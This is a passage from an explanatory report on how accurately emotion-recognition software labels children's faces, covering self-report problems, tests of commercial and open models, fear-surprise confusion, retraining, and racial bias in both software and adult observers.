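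The two theories explain this gap differently. According to basic-emotion theory, a three-year-old can feel disgust without having a word for it, so the child's report is incomplete and the face might show what is missing. Constructionists hold that children begin with general pleasant and unpleasant states and divide them into specific emotions as they learn the concepts. On that view, a three-year-old who says only "bad" may be giving a complete report, and software that returns "disgust: 0.8" adds a distinction the child does not feel.

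Researchers can use other sources, but each has its own problem:

- **Parents and teachers** know the child and the situation. But they also look at the child's face, so if they agree with the software, they may both be making the same mistake.
- **The situation** is how Campos and his colleagues first decided that babies were angry. One child who loses a cookie is furious, and another is puzzled or doesn't much mind.
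- **Physiology** doesn't depend on words. In Campion's study, heart rate during the anxious, sad and happy clips differed from the resting level each time, which suggests that the children reacted to all three. But a change in heart rate does not identify the emotion.

The reply about poor self-report is therefore reasonable, and a correlation between a face and a report can't refute it. But if children's reports are too poor to be evidence against the software's scores, people who sell or use the software can't cite agreement with those reports as evidence for the scores, including the 0.98 from the comparison group.

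The reply that children's reports are unreliable is also less convincing for older children. In the study by Castro and colleagues, seven- to nine-year-olds' reports agreed with what observers saw, which would be unlikely if the reports were mostly noise. The textbook expressions of negative emotion matched neither the children's reports nor the observers' judgments.

### How to tell a poor report from an uninformative face

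A third measure can show whether the face or the report is at fault. Suppose researchers record the face ($F$), the child's report ($R$) and some behaviour that reflects the emotion without involving the face ($B$), such as whether the child backs away from the screen or asks to see the clip again. If the three measures have nothing in common except the emotion, the correlation between the face and the emotion itself follows from the correlations between the measures:

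$$r_{F,\text{emotion}} = \sqrt{\frac{r_{FR}\; r_{FB}}{r_{RB}}}$$

Swapping the letters in the same formula gives the figure for the report. The invented numbers below show two studies in which the face and the report agree equally poorly, for opposite reasons.

| | Poor self-report | Uninformative face |
|---|---|---|
| Face with report | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Face with behaviour | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| Report with behaviour | 0.10 | 0.50 |
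| Face with emotion (calculated) | 0.71 | 0.14 |
| Report with emotion (calculated) | 0.14 | 0.71 |

The assumption that the measures share nothing else is hard to meet. If the people who judge the behaviour can see the child's face, their judgements will agree with the software simply because both rely on the face. *Faces in the wild* sensibly had its students rate non-facial behaviour. Each child should also watch many clips, so that researchers can compare the same child when amused and when bored. Children should answer some questions twice to show how consistent their reports are.

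Age and the presence of other children would provide two further tests. If poor self-report is the main problem, agreement between face and report should improve between ages five and eleven, as children learn to describe their feelings. If control of the face is the main problem, agreement should get worse over the same years and drop when other children are watching. Researchers could film the same children watching similar clips alone and then beside three classmates, and ask them in private both times what they felt. The presence of classmates does not make children worse at describing their feelings, so a drop in agreement would suggest that they were controlling their faces.

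## How accurately the software labels children's faces

Even if children's faces showed exactly what they felt, the software would still have to label their expressions correctly. The tests below compare the software's labels with the expressions that photographers asked for or the emotions that viewers saw, so even a perfect score would not establish what the children felt.

Three tests of commercial services appeared in 2017, 2019 and 2020. Microsoft has since retired the service included in all three, and at least one other provider, Amazon, has changed its emotion categories, so the results describe the services as they were when tested.

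### Microsoft's service on four collections of photographs

In *Addressing Bias in Machine Learning Algorithms* (2017), Howard, Zhang and Horvitz ran Microsoft's Emotion API on 1,800 photographs from four research collections. NIMH-ChEFS shows Americans aged 10 to 17, the Dartmouth set covers ages 5 to 16, Radboud has ten Dutch children, and CEPS has 17 Brazilian children aged 6 to 11. In three of the collections, the researchers kept only pictures in which at least 75% of human raters had named the intended emotion. For CEPS, they had to accept its creators' 60% cutoff. The service was therefore tested on unusually clear expressions.

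| Share labelled correctly | NIMH-ChEFS | Dartmouth | Radboud | CEPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Happiness | 100% | 100% | 100% | 95% |
| Neutral | 100% | 99% | 100% | 92% |
| Surprise | none in the set | 91% | 100% | 81% |
| Sadness | 48% | 64% | 95% | 52% |
| Disgust | none in the set | 55% | 100% | 10% |
| Anger | 43% | 35% | 54% | 50% |
| Fear | 13% | 25% | 33% | 5% |
| All pictures | 62% | 81% | 83% | 61% |

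(The Radboud total includes eight pictures of contempt.)

The bottom row makes the service look more accurate where happy faces are common. The Dartmouth selection has 302 happy faces and only 20 fearful ones, presumably because raters had trouble agreeing on fear. If each emotion counts equally, the Dartmouth score drops from 81% to 67%.

Programs that other researchers built specifically for children did no better overall than Microsoft's. One trained on the Dartmouth pictures scored 79% on them, while Microsoft's scored 81%. On NIMH-ChEFS, the children's program scored 68% and Microsoft's scored 62%. Microsoft's program was weak mainly on a few emotions, and it did worst on fear in every collection.

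### Why fear came out as surprise

Howard and colleagues published counts for 162 fearful faces. The service labeled 107 of them surprised, only 26 fearful, and the other 29 neutral, sad or happy. It never made the reverse error of labeling one of the 184 surprised faces fearful.

The textbook expressions for the two emotions overlap heavily:

| Action unit | Movement | Surprise | Fear |
|---|---|---|---|
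| AU1 | Inner brow rises | Yes | Yes |
| AU2 | Outer brow rises | Yes | Yes |
| AU5 | Upper eyelid rises | Yes | Yes |
| AU25 or AU26 | Lips part or jaw drops | Yes | Yes |
| AU4 | Brow lowers | No | Yes |
| AU7 | Eyelid tightens | No | Yes |
| AU20 | Lips stretch sideways | No | Yes |

A fearful face has all the features of a surprised one, but also has stretched lips and tense eyelids. If a seven-year-old asked to look scared for a photograph opens her eyes and mouth wide but forgets those additional features, she makes a textbook surprised face.

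Overlap explains why the software confuses the two emotions, but it doesn't explain why the mistakes all go the same way. The balance of the training pictures probably does. When a network has to choose between two labels for an ambiguous face, the best choice depends on the evidence in the face and on how common each label was in training:

$$\frac{P(\text{fear}\mid\text{face})}{P(\text{surprise}\mid\text{face})} = \frac{P(\text{face}\mid\text{fear})}{P(\text{face}\mid\text{surprise})} \times \frac{P(\text{fear})}{P(\text{surprise})}$$

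Suppose a slightly tense eyelid is three times as common on fearful faces as on surprised ones, but the training set has five surprised faces for every fearful one. Among the training faces with a tense eyelid, three are then fearful for every five that are surprised, so the network scores "surprise" higher even though the eyelid is evidence of fear. It will do this for every such face, and it will almost never label surprised children's faces "fear".

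The confusion is not specific to children. Adults in New Guinea made the same mistake. Microsoft's own research network also made it, but with only 29% of fearful faces, compared with 66% for these children.

Customers could not retrain Microsoft's network, so Howard and colleagues added a step to correct its output. They calculated seven distances, such as the height of the open mouth, from the facial landmarks that Microsoft's Face API supplied. Whenever the API labelled a face "surprise", a small classifier, deliberately biased towards fear, used these distances to reclassify it as surprise or fear. A second classifier then rechecked the faces that the first had changed to fear.

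CEPS provides the cleanest test because the researchers trained the correction only on pictures from the other three collections. The share of fearful CEPS faces that the system recognised rose from 5% to 55%, or from one picture to eleven, and it recognised as many surprised faces as before. On the Dartmouth pictures, it recognised nine more fearful faces, a rise from 25% to 70%, but about ten fewer surprised ones. Without the second classifier, it would have recognised 91% of the Dartmouth fearful faces but only 79% of the surprised ones. A hospital looking for frightened children might accept that trade, but a school that sends a note home about every frightened pupil might not.

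### A fear label that was never wrong

Bryant and Howard (2019), in *A Comparative Analysis of Emotion-Detecting AI Systems*, extended the test to eight services: Affectiva, Amazon, Face++, Google, Kairos, Microsoft, Sighthound and Skybiometry. They ran the services between May and July 2018 on the same four collections and a fifth, the Child Affective Facial Expression set (CAFE), which shows children aged two to eight. A similar filter for agreement among raters left 2,589 pictures.

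Happiness and surprise were the easiest emotions to label for every service except Kairos, and fear and sadness were among the hardest. Google had the highest average sensitivity, but it returned no scores for fear or disgust, so Bryant and Howard left those pictures out of its average. Amazon also had no fear category at the time. Affectiva's average sensitivity was 48.9%, although the company reported accuracy in the high nineties for key emotions. Its software failed to find a face in 15% of the pictures.

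Microsoft's service labelled 16.5% of fearful faces as fearful (its sensitivity), and every face it labelled as fearful was in fact fearful (a positive predictive value of 100%). A teacher who relied on it would have had good reason to take a "fear" label seriously, but almost no reason to feel reassured when the label didn't appear.

The software's "fear" labels were 100% correct in the test, but they might not be in a school. The test included more than 2,000 faces that were not fearful, and the service labeled none of them as fearful. When an error doesn't occur in $n$ independent trials, the upper end of a 95% confidence interval for its true rate is about $3/n$, which here is 0.15%. If a classroom camera captured 10,000 faces, of which 20 looked fearful, the software would detect about three of the 20. At a false alarm rate of 0.15%, it would also wrongly label about 15 other faces as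 fearful, so only about one "fear" label in six would be right. The true rate may well be much lower, but the test is a poor guide to it because the pictures were posed and included few unusual expressions that weren't fearful.

Bryant and Howard also compared children with adults. Microsoft's average sensitivity across the emotions was 59% for children, close to the 61.3% that a separate study had found for adults. Sighthound's was 62.1% for children and 76.1% for adults. Microsoft's similar results for the two age groups are hard to interpret because the adult pictures came from different collections and Bryant and Howard had removed the most ambiguous pictures of children. Two years earlier, Howard and colleagues had used an adult benchmark of 88%, and the same results for children would fall far short of it.

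The comparison with people has a similar flaw. The researchers had chosen pictures that human raters agreed on, so the human scores had to be high. Bryant and Howard point out that human raters scored above 80% on every basic emotion, a level no service reached on more than two of the six.

### Four services and a game of charades

Posed photographs are easier to label than anything a classroom camera would record. *The Performance of Emotion Classifiers for Children With Parent-Reported Autism* (Kalantarian, Jedoui and colleagues, 2020) tested software from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Sighthound on frames from videos of 21 autistic children, whose average age was about seven. The children were playing a charades game in which a parent holds a phone to their own forehead. The screen shows the child an emoji or a face to act out, and the phone films the child while the parent guesses.

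Two people labelled each frame. The researchers dropped frames the two labelled differently, blurred frames, and the few in which the child looked scared or confused. This left 2,602 frames.

| Label from the two raters | Frames | Amazon | Google | Microsoft | Sighthound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 1,393 | 49% | no such label | 53% | 65% |
| Happy | 864 | 82% | 78% | 80% | 63% |
| Surprised | 165 | 57% | 56% | 48% | 55% |
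| Disgusted | 69 | 6% | no such label | 0% | 14% |
| Sad | 60 | 32% | 17% | 33% | 22% |
| Angry | 51 | 6% | 12% | 6% | 12% |
| All frames | 2,602 | 58% | not comparable | 59% | 60% |

No service labelled more than 60.2% of the frames correctly. Labelling every frame "neutral" would have been correct 53.5% of the time. The three services that had all the labels correctly labelled between 13% and 16% of the 180 sad, disgusted and angry frames.

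Some of these failures come from the scoring. Kalantarian and colleagues counted an answer from Amazon, Microsoft or Sighthound as wrong if its confidence was 70% or less, even if the label was right. The rule is reasonable, but a lower threshold would have raised both sensitivity and the number of false alarms.

The services also disagreed with one another. For one frame that both human raters called neutral, Amazon returned "confused", Sighthound "disgusted" and Microsoft "happy", while Google returned no clear emotion. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance on a scale where 1 is perfect, was 0.74 for the two raters and lower for every pair of services, including 0.2 for Google and Sighthound. A school that switched providers could therefore get quite different results for the same children.

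The study had no comparison group of children without autism. Autistic children may express emotions differently, but these children were also moving, acting and sometimes covering their faces with their hands, which would make any child harder to label than a child in a photographer's studio. The labels also describe the emotions the children were acting out, which may differ from what they felt. A boy who pulls an angry face in a game with his mother is probably enjoying himself, but a service that labeled him happy would have been marked wrong.

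### Five open models in 2026

*Whose Face Is It Anyway?* (Hallmen, Kampa and André, October 2026), the most detailed recent test, compared how five models that anyone can download label children's faces. All five were trained to label expressions using AffectNet, a huge collection of web photographs, mostly of adults, and their documentation mentions no curated collection of children's faces. All were tested on the same pictures, with the same categories and scoring, so differences in test conditions cannot explain differences in their results.

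The table shows accuracy on four child collections and, in the last column, on AffectNet's own test pictures with seven categories.

| Model | Radboud children (80 pictures) | ChildEFES (158) | NIMH-ChEFS (533) | CAFE (1,192) | AffectNet, mostly adults |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EmoNet | 96% | 76% | 67% | 63% | 59% |
| EmotiEffLib | 95% | 70% | 69% | 64% | 68% |
| DDAMFN++ | 96% | 74% | 58% | 64% | 65% |
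| OpenFace 3.0 | 89% | 60% | 48% | 49% | 54% |
| LibreFace | 66% | 53% | 68% | 58% | 50% |

Every model scored between 9 and 40 percentage points lower on CAFE than on the Radboud children. The Radboud pictures are studio portraits of people who had practised their expressions. CAFE shows younger children, with their mouths open in some pictures and closed in others. Hallmen and colleagues used all of the CAFE pictures, including those that human raters had found hard.

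The last column casts doubt on Hallmen and colleagues' description of this as a gap between adults and children. The five models average 59.5% on CAFE and 59.1% on AffectNet, the type of picture they were trained on. They seem to be about as bad at labeling ordinary web pictures of adults as pictures of small children. The audit acknowledges that it does not isolate the effect of age, which would require pictures of adults and children taken under the same conditions.

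Untrained adults named the intended expression in CAFE pictures 66% of the time on average, only slightly more often than the best three models. The pictures themselves are probably part of the difficulty, since a four-year-old who is asked to look disgusted may not manage it.

The five models again mislabeled fear as surprise. On average, they labeled 56% of CAFE's fearful faces "surprise" and 38% "fear". The models have different designs, and none is Microsoft's 2017 network, so the confusion does not depend on one company's engineering. Other mistakes were less consistent across models. The share of angry faces labeled "disgust" ranged from zero for LibreFace to 63% for OpenFace.

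### Open mouths

The clearest pattern in the audit was lower accuracy on open-mouthed faces. Pooled over the models, accuracy on CAFE was 46% for open mouths and 69% for closed ones. This comparison is slightly unfair, because CAFE's surprised faces all fall into one of the two groups. When Hallmen and colleagues compared only the six expressions that appear in both groups, and weighted them equally, accuracy was still 10 to 21 percentage points lower for open mouths, depending on the model.

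Of the errors on open-mouthed faces, 65% were incorrect "surprise" labels. LibreFace estimated how far each child's jaw had dropped (AU26), and the pictures were divided into thirds by that estimate. On average, 7% of the models labeled a picture "surprise" in the third with the least jaw drop, compared with 21% in the middle third and 51% in the top third. Parted lips (AU25) were less strongly associated with "surprise" labels. OpenFace's jaw-drop estimates correlated with these labels about as strongly as LibreFace's (0.49 against 0.50), but nobody checked either set of estimates by hand.

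Some of that correlation is unavoidable, since a dropped jaw is part of both fear and surprise. But the models also label neutral and happy faces with open mouths as surprised. Children open their mouths to read aloud, sing, yawn, chew a pencil or breathe when they have a cold, so software used in a classroom could often label them as surprised when they are not.

In the NIMH-ChEFS photographs, the models were also 6 percentage points less accurate when the child looked aside than when the child faced the camera. This drop is small, but it could often affect results in lessons, where pupils spend much of their time looking at a book, a screen or each other. Accuracy also varied with ethnicity, but not noticeably between boys and girls.

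### Children who are not posing

Hallmen and colleagues then tested the models on two video collections of children reacting spontaneously. In LIRIS-CSE, each clip has one of six emotion labels. The models labelled individual frames, and the most frequent label was taken as the model's answer for the clip. Always answering "happy" would be right for 34.2% of the clips. The models were right for between 30% and 42%, even though the researchers reported each model's result at its best setting.

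The other collection, EmoReact, allows several emotions per clip, so the researchers reported the AUC. The models averaged between 0.54 and 0.62, not far above the 0.5 expected from guessing. They detected only happiness appreciably better than chance. Zaharieva and colleagues found something similar when they tested a commercial product on babies.

One reason for the poor results is that the label describes the whole clip, while the software analyzes single frames, most of which show a neutral face or one still forming an expression. The researchers tried choosing the frame in which the face had moved furthest from rest, but this did not help because the children moved their faces most when talking or turning their heads. The researchers suggest that software would need to follow an expression over time.

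Their results for valence, or pleasantness, suggest that EmoNet's accuracy drops mostly because of the move from web photographs to unposed video, rather than because the faces are children's. On a measure of agreement where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is none, EmoNet scored 0.68 on AffectNet, the web photographs it was trained on. It scored 0.22 on video of the children in EmoReact and 0.21 on video of adults in everyday situations.

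The software may be no less accurate for children than for adults on unposed video, but its scores for both are too low for that to be a reason to use it.

### Refitting the last layer

Hallmen and colleagues also asked which part of the network was failing. A network of this type first turns the face into a long list of numbers, its features, which describe things such as the shape of the mouth. The last layer then converts the features $h$ into one raw number for each emotion:

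$$z_k = w_k \cdot h + b_k$$

The weights $w_k$ determine how much each feature counts towards emotion $k$, and $b_k$ raises or lowers the score for that emotion by the same amount for every face. New weights may be enough to distinguish a frightened child from a surprised one, but only if the features capture the difference.

The researchers refitted only the last layer of each model, using pictures of 108 CAFE children, and tested it on 46 other children from the same collection. Accuracy rose from 48–66% to 75–91%. OpenFace, previously the least accurate of the five, rose from 48% to 86%. So the features already contained most of the necessary information, but the original last layer mapped it poorly to emotion labels.

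These scores are higher than the 66% that untrained adults achieve on CAFE, but the refitted models were trained on hundreds of labeled CAFE pictures, an advantage the adults didn't have. The training fitted the models to the faces children in this collection make when a photographer asks for fear. This helps a great deal in predicting CAFE's labels, but it gives no information about whether any of the children were afraid.

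In a more practical version, the researchers mixed pictures of adults and children and weighted the children's pictures ten times as heavily. Accuracy rose by 21 to 27 percentage points on CAFE and by 13 to 28 on NIMH-ChEFS, while accuracy on adults fell by at most 1.5. The change also reduced the problem with open mouths. EmotiEffLib's accuracy rose from 49% to 85% on open-mouthed CAFE faces and from 49% to 70% on fearful faces. Most of the improvement came with the first 10 to 25 children, with about eight pictures of each child.

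The benefit of refitting the last layer mostly didn't carry over to new children in new places. When each model's last layer was refitted on three of the child collections and tested on the fourth, two models improved by an average of only 4 or 5 points, and EmotiEffLib hardly changed. EmoNet and LibreFace got worse, and LibreFace lost 18 points on NIMH-ChEFS. The features for a given expression shift in a different direction in each collection, so weights fitted to one collection are wrong for another.

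A school is in effect another collection of pictures, with its own cameras, lighting and pupils, so it would need labelled pictures of its own children to benefit from tuning the software. Asking 25 pupils to pose might take an afternoon, but the software would then be tuned to posed expressions. Tuning it to ordinary lessons would require labels for unposed faces, which would have to come from viewers, who often disagree, or from the children, who can't always describe what they feel.

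### How much of the problem is age

Gaya-Morey, Sanchez-Perez and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the gap in FER*, looked at age more directly. They trained three networks of different designs on 257,168 AffectNet pictures and tested them on posed, front-facing photographs of children, adults under 60 and older people. They reported the F1 score, which combines sensitivity $S$ and positive predictive value $P$:

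$$F_1 = \frac{2SP}{S+P}$$

F1 is high only when sensitivity and positive predictive value are both high. Microsoft's fear label from 2018, with a sensitivity of 0.165 and a positive predictive value of 1, would have an F1 of 0.28.

| Network | Children | Adults under 60 | Adults 60 and over |
|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNetV3 | 0.78 | 0.83 | 0.73 |
| Swin Transformer | 0.74 | 0.83 | 0.75 |
| ConvNeXt | 0.78 | 0.84 | 0.75 |

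The scores for children are 0.05 to 0.08 below those for adults under 60. Some of this modest difference may come from the photographs, because the two age groups share only one collection, Radboud. The networks often labeled sad and angry children neutral, whereas they labeled neutral older people sad or angry. They confused fear with surprise most often in children.

Gaya-Morey and colleagues then tried to remove the bias by changing the training. The simplest method gives less weight to pictures whose combination of age group and expression is more common. If the rarest combination has 100 pictures and there are 10,000 pictures of happy adults, each picture of a happy adult counts one hundredth as much as a picture from the rarest combination. AffectNet does not record ages, so the researchers estimated them with another program, whose typical error is about five years.

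The method raised ConvNeXt's score for older people from 0.75 to 0.81, but the score for children slipped from 0.78 to 0.77. Neither this method nor two others that used age information reduced the confusion between fear and surprise in children's faces, so a shortage of children in the training data can't be the only cause. Gaya-Morey and colleagues suggest that the network may have learned to use forehead wrinkles as a sign of fear, and children's foreheads are smooth. They also suggest that children may make the two expressions more alike. If the people who labelled AffectNet confused frightened children with surprised ones, giving those pictures more weight would reinforce the mistake.

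Refitting the last layer did reduce the confusion in the audit. The results may differ because Hallmen and colleagues supplied new labelled pictures from the collection they were testing, while Gaya-Morey and colleagues gave more weight to web pictures already in the networks' training data.

A study of younger and older adults shows how researchers could separate errors caused by the face from errors caused by the software. Wang (2026), in *Faces or Models?*, tested five open models on 171 adults aged 19 to 80, all photographed with the same lighting, background and pose. Accuracy was 11.7 to 15.2 percentage points lower for the oldest group than for the youngest. Human raters also did worse on the older faces, by 8.6 points, so part of the loss comes from the faces themselves. Refitting the models' last layer on older faces reduced the gap between the age groups to about 4 points or less.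 The same design would work for children, and researchers could start with the Radboud set, which includes both adults and children.

### From open models to commercial services

Hallmen and colleagues, Gaya-Morey and colleagues, and Wang all tested models that had public weights or that they had trained themselves. A school would more likely buy a service from a company such as Amazon or MorphCast, so these results are only indirect evidence about the product it would use. The company may have trained its model on images of many more children. It may also use a different list of emotions, combine several video frames, or update the model without telling customers.

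A small change in how a photograph is cropped can greatly reduce a model's accuracy. Wang repeated the test with a slightly looser crop around each face, adding a margin of up to 30% of the width of the detected box. For three of the five models, accuracy on young adults fell by between 26 and 44 percentage points, and two of these models stopped recognising happy faces altogether. Accuracy for the other two models changed by about 5 points. A customer who sends a photograph to an online service cannot see how the service crops it, and can't infer the service's accuracy from that of a similar network that crops differently.

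There are still reasons to expect commercial software to share some of the open models' faults. Fear and surprise look similar on a face, which affects any software that uses these categories. Like the open models, the commercial services of 2017 to 2020 did well on happiness and badly on most negative emotions. They also did worse outside the studio. Gaya-Morey and colleagues mention a test in which FaceReader agreed strongly with human raters on computer-generated faces of most age groups, but not on children's. This evidence is enough to put the burden of proof on the provider, but not to predict the accuracy of any particular product.

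Refitting is also less useful to customers of a commercial service, because they normally receive only the scores and not the features behind them. The provider could refit the last layer on each school's pupils if it had labelled pictures of them. Otherwise, the school could build a correction on top of the scores, as Howard and colleagues did.

As of late 2026, no one seems to have published a test of current commercial services on children's faces, which would settle more than any of these comparisons. The closest work tested general-purpose AI models that accept both pictures and text. A school could ask such a model what a child in a photograph appears to feel. According to eMHIC's *Can AI Read Human Emotions?*, three of these models correctly named between 74% and 86% of the expressions in a standard set of posed photographs of adults, with OpenAI's GPT-4o scoring highest. The models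 mislabeled fearful faces as surprised in 36% to 52% of cases.

In a classroom setting the results were much worse. Goyal, Shah and Rao (2026), in *Zero-Shot Vision-Language Models for Classroom Engagement Recognition*, asked five models, again including GPT-4o, how engaged students were. On 300 video clips of individual students, kappa never rose above 0.10, so agreement with the reference labels was barely better than chance. The models often gave the same answer for 85% to 100% of the pictures. These scores may already be out of date because newer models have overtaken all five, and they measure engagement, which is not one of the basic emotions. Rewording the question also changed accuracy by up to 32 percentage points on identical images, a problem the older emotion services did not have. Two teachers who phrased the same question differently could therefore get different answers about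 the same child.

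## How accuracy varies across ethnic groups and cultures

Facial emotion recognition software may be less accurate for some ethnic groups in a school than its average accuracy for children suggests. This can happen for at least three reasons, each with a different remedy.

A system may be less accurate for an ethnic group because its engineers trained it on too few faces from that group. In *Addressing Racial Bias in Facial Emotion Recognition* (2023), Fan, Xiao and Washington looked for such shortages in AffectNet, the collection of web images used to train the five models in the 2026 child audit. They used a program to guess the race of the faces in 259,280 of its pictures. It classified 67.3% as European-American, 7.4% as African-American, 6.1% as East Asian and 1.8% as South Asian. The program seems to be less reliable on South Asian faces, so the last figure is rough. To show that a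 shortage causes errors, researchers have to add faces from the group, change nothing else, and see whether accuracy rises.

The people who labelled the training pictures may also have read the same expression differently on faces from different ethnic groups. Pictures that show the same muscle movements but have different labels depending on the group would be evidence of this. Adding more pictures won't fix the problem if the same people label them.

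Accuracy may also vary because people in different cultures make different expressions. Researchers can test this by filming people from each culture in the same situation and coding their facial movements, as Ekman and Friesen did with students in Tokyo and California. If the movements differ, the provider needs labels from people who know the local expressions.

### FaceReader and DeepFace on Taiwanese faces

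Li, Yeh and Huang (2023), in *The cross-race effect in automatic facial expression recognition violates measurement invariance*, compared FaceReader 9 with DeepFace, a free program. They used posed photographs of adults from two Western collections (Radboud and Karolinska) and two Taiwanese collections, one of 29 professional performers and the other of 61 people, 41 of them older adults. They kept only pictures on which at least 90% of human raters agreed, which left too few fearful and disgusted faces to analyse.

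| Correctly labelled | FaceReader, Western | FaceReader, Taiwanese | DeepFace, Western | DeepFace, Taiwanese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Happy | 100% | 95.5% | 100% | 88.5% |
| Surprised | 100% | 93.2% | 68.2% | 65.2% |
| Angry | 98.2% | 64.7% | 85.7% | 61.8% |
| Sad | 100% | 58.7% | 79.1% | 47.8% |
| All pictures | 99.6% | 89.0% | 87.1% | 76.5% |

Happy faces make up 58% of the Taiwanese pictures but only 41% of the Western ones, which makes the gap in accuracy look smaller than it is. When each expression counts equally, FaceReader's accuracy is 78% on Taiwanese faces and still 99.6% on Western ones.

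Two other features of the study probably exaggerate the gap. The Western collections contain no older adults, and FaceReader was right on 91.8% of the younger Taiwanese faces but only 77.3% of the older ones. The filter for clear expressions was also weaker for the collection of 61 people. That collection had only four sets of ratings, each an average over one sex and age group, so a picture could pass even if many raters had disagreed. FaceReader scored 78% on that collection and 93% on the performers, whose pictures 400 people had rated. These problems don't explain the whole gap, however, because FaceReader recognised only 64% of the sad faces even among the younger adults.

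Li and colleagues think the cause is a shortage of East Asian faces in the training data, which they infer from the general scarcity of such pictures rather than from a record of what Noldus used. They doubt that bone structure is responsible, because men's faces are more chiselled than women's and both programs did equally well on men and women. That argument is indirect, since the differences between men's and women's faces aren't the same as those between Taiwanese and European faces.

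A shortage of East Asian training images is also a less convincing explanation for FaceReader than for DeepFace, because the researchers had switched FaceReader to Noldus' model for East Asian faces. That model may still have been trained on too few pictures, or the Taiwanese people photographed may have shown sadness and anger in ways that human raters recognised but the software had not learned. The FACS training given to the people in the Radboud photos can't be the main reason for the gap in accuracy, because FaceReader also scored 99% on the Karolinska photos, whose subjects were less thoroughly coached.

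Testing FaceReader on photographs of people of Taiwanese descent who grew up in Europe could separate these explanations. If it recognised their sad faces, culture would be the better explanation. If it missed them as often as it missed sad faces in Taiwan, the problem would be how it processes East Asian faces.

Noldus also offers a model for children. An East Asian eight-year-old fits both special models, and Li and colleagues tested only adults.

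### Whether more faces would help

Fan and colleagues tested the shortage explanation by varying the ethnic make-up of the training data. They first used CAFE, the collection of young children's posed faces. They trained a network on five children from each of the other ethnic groups and zero to ten children from the group they were studying. When that group went from zero children to five, an equal share, the network's F1 score on it rose by an average of 27.2 percentage points. Some of the rise may come from having more pictures overall, because the training set also grew from 20 children to 25.

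A repeat of the experiment on AffectNet used 3,500 pictures from each of the other groups. The F1 score for the group whose share was varied stayed at about 55%, whatever that share was. So a shortage of one group's faces seems to matter a good deal in a tiny collection of posed pictures and much less in a large, varied one. The results cover African-American, East Asian, European-American and Latino faces, but not South Asian ones.

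Fan and colleagues suspect the labels are part of the remaining problem. Only 12 people labelled AffectNet, and most pictures had a single labeller. When two labellers judged the same pictures, they agreed on 79.6% of the happy faces but only 50.8% of the neutral ones. A provider that promises more diverse training pictures has therefore not shown that its software will work equally well for everyone.

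### Negative labels on Black men's faces

In *Racial Influence on Automated Perceptions of Emotions*, Rhue (2018) ran photographs of professional basketball players through Face++ and Microsoft's Face API. Both services scored Black players as having more negative emotions than white players. Face++ scored them as angrier even after Rhue controlled for how much they were smiling. Microsoft's scored them as more contemptuous when their expressions were ambiguous, but the difference disappeared as their smiles widened.

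Rhue wrote in The Conversation that, on average, Face++ rated Black faces twice as angry as white faces, and Microsoft's service rated them three times as contemptuous. For example, Face++ detected smiles on two players, Collison and Hayward, but scored Collison, who is Black, as almost as angry as he was happy. Microsoft's service scored Collison 93% for happiness and Hayward 98%.

Tripling a score may not change much in practice if it starts close to zero, as the contempt scores did in Microsoft's own demonstration. Rhue also had no reference labels, so the study shows that the scores differed but not which ones were wrong. Matching players on their smiles doesn't rule out other differences in expression, such as how they held their brows. Still, if the two companies' products erred, they erred in the same direction, and that direction matches a familiar stereotype.

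In a later study, *Auditing Facial Emotion Recognition Datasets for Posed Expressions and Racial Bias*, Khan and Stinson (2025) ran two open models on FairFace, a large collection of faces with balanced race labels. They selected 2,650 of the results, spread across races and predicted emotions, and noted whether each person was smiling or had a neutral face. The table covers only faces that the models labelled angry, sad, disgusted or contemptuous.

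| Race, as viewers judged it | Smiling | Neutral | Smiling or neutral |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 23.4% | 32.7% | 56.1% |
| Latino | 29.8% | 42.7% | 72.5% |
| Southeast Asian | 37.7% | 41.6% | 79.3% |
| East Asian | 35.6% | 47.8% | 83.4% |
| Black | 33.0% | 51.2% | 84.2% |
| Indian | 35.2% | 53.9% | 89.1% |

If a smiling or neutral face should never get a negative label, at most 44% of the negative labels were correct for white people and at most 16% for Black people. That is a large difference for someone who has to act on an "angry" label.

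The models may not be the only cause of these racial differences. Khan and Stinson assume that unbiased software would produce the same percentages for every race. But these percentages reflect the labels' positive predictive value, so they would differ even without bias if scowls were rarer in FairFace's pictures of some groups. The coders could also see each person's race when they decided whether a face was neutral.

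### White, Black and South Asian children

The child audit by Hallmen and colleagues compared ethnic groups within CAFE. Pooled over the five models, accuracy was 61% for white children, 60% for Black children and 53% for South Asian children. Each child appears in several pictures, and treating those pictures as independent would have exaggerated the certainty, so the researchers based their tests on children. The difference between Black and white children could easily be due to chance (p = 0.88).

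All five models did worse on the only ten South Asian children in CAFE than on the set as a whole (p = 0.02). Hallmen and colleagues call this result exploratory, which is sensible because South Asian children were the lowest-scoring of five groups, and the lowest of five will often look unusually low by chance. The simplest correction multiplies the p-value by five, which gives 0.10.

Hallmen and colleagues reject skin tone as the cause. If dark skin lowered accuracy by reflecting less light, accuracy should have been lowest for Black children, but it was almost the same as for white children. This is a good argument against a large effect of skin tone in these photographs, but it is weaker as a general claim because the researchers had race labels rather than measurements of skin tone. CAFE's pictures also have a plain white background, and a cheap camera in a dim classroom might lose more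 detail on darker faces.

The audit's alternative hypothesis is that the adult training collections contain too few South Asian faces. This is consistent with the estimate that 1.8% of AffectNet's faces are South Asian. It is also consistent with the pattern of errors. For South Asian children, 43% of the wrong labels were "surprise", 20% were "disgust" and 15% were "anger", whereas most errors on open-mouthed faces were "surprise". The audit also cites the benefit of refitting the last layer, but refitting helped with CAFE in general, so it can't show why South Asian children scored lower.

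Software can be equally accurate for Black and white children and still mislabel Black children as angry more often. Suppose it mislabels 40 of 100 pictures in each group, and wrongly labels 10 of the white children and 20 of the Black children angry. Accuracy is 60% for both groups, but twice as many Black children get a false "angry" label. The audit does not break down the errors for Black and white children this way, so it doesn't rule out the pattern that Rhue found in adults.

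### Adults who see anger in Black children's faces

Adults can also misread children's expressions differently depending on race. Amy Halberstadt and colleagues asked college students training to be teachers to judge the expressions of 72 Black and white child actors. Experts had trained the children to move particular facial muscles so that, as the researchers explain in The Conversation, nobody could attribute the results to Black children making angry faces more often. The students were 36% more likely to see anger in a Black child's non-angry expression than in the same expression on a white child.

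Cooke and Halberstadt showed 152 American parents forty children's expressions, none of them angry. According to Reynolds (2021), the older the parents thought a Black child was, the more likely they were to mistake the child's expression for anger.

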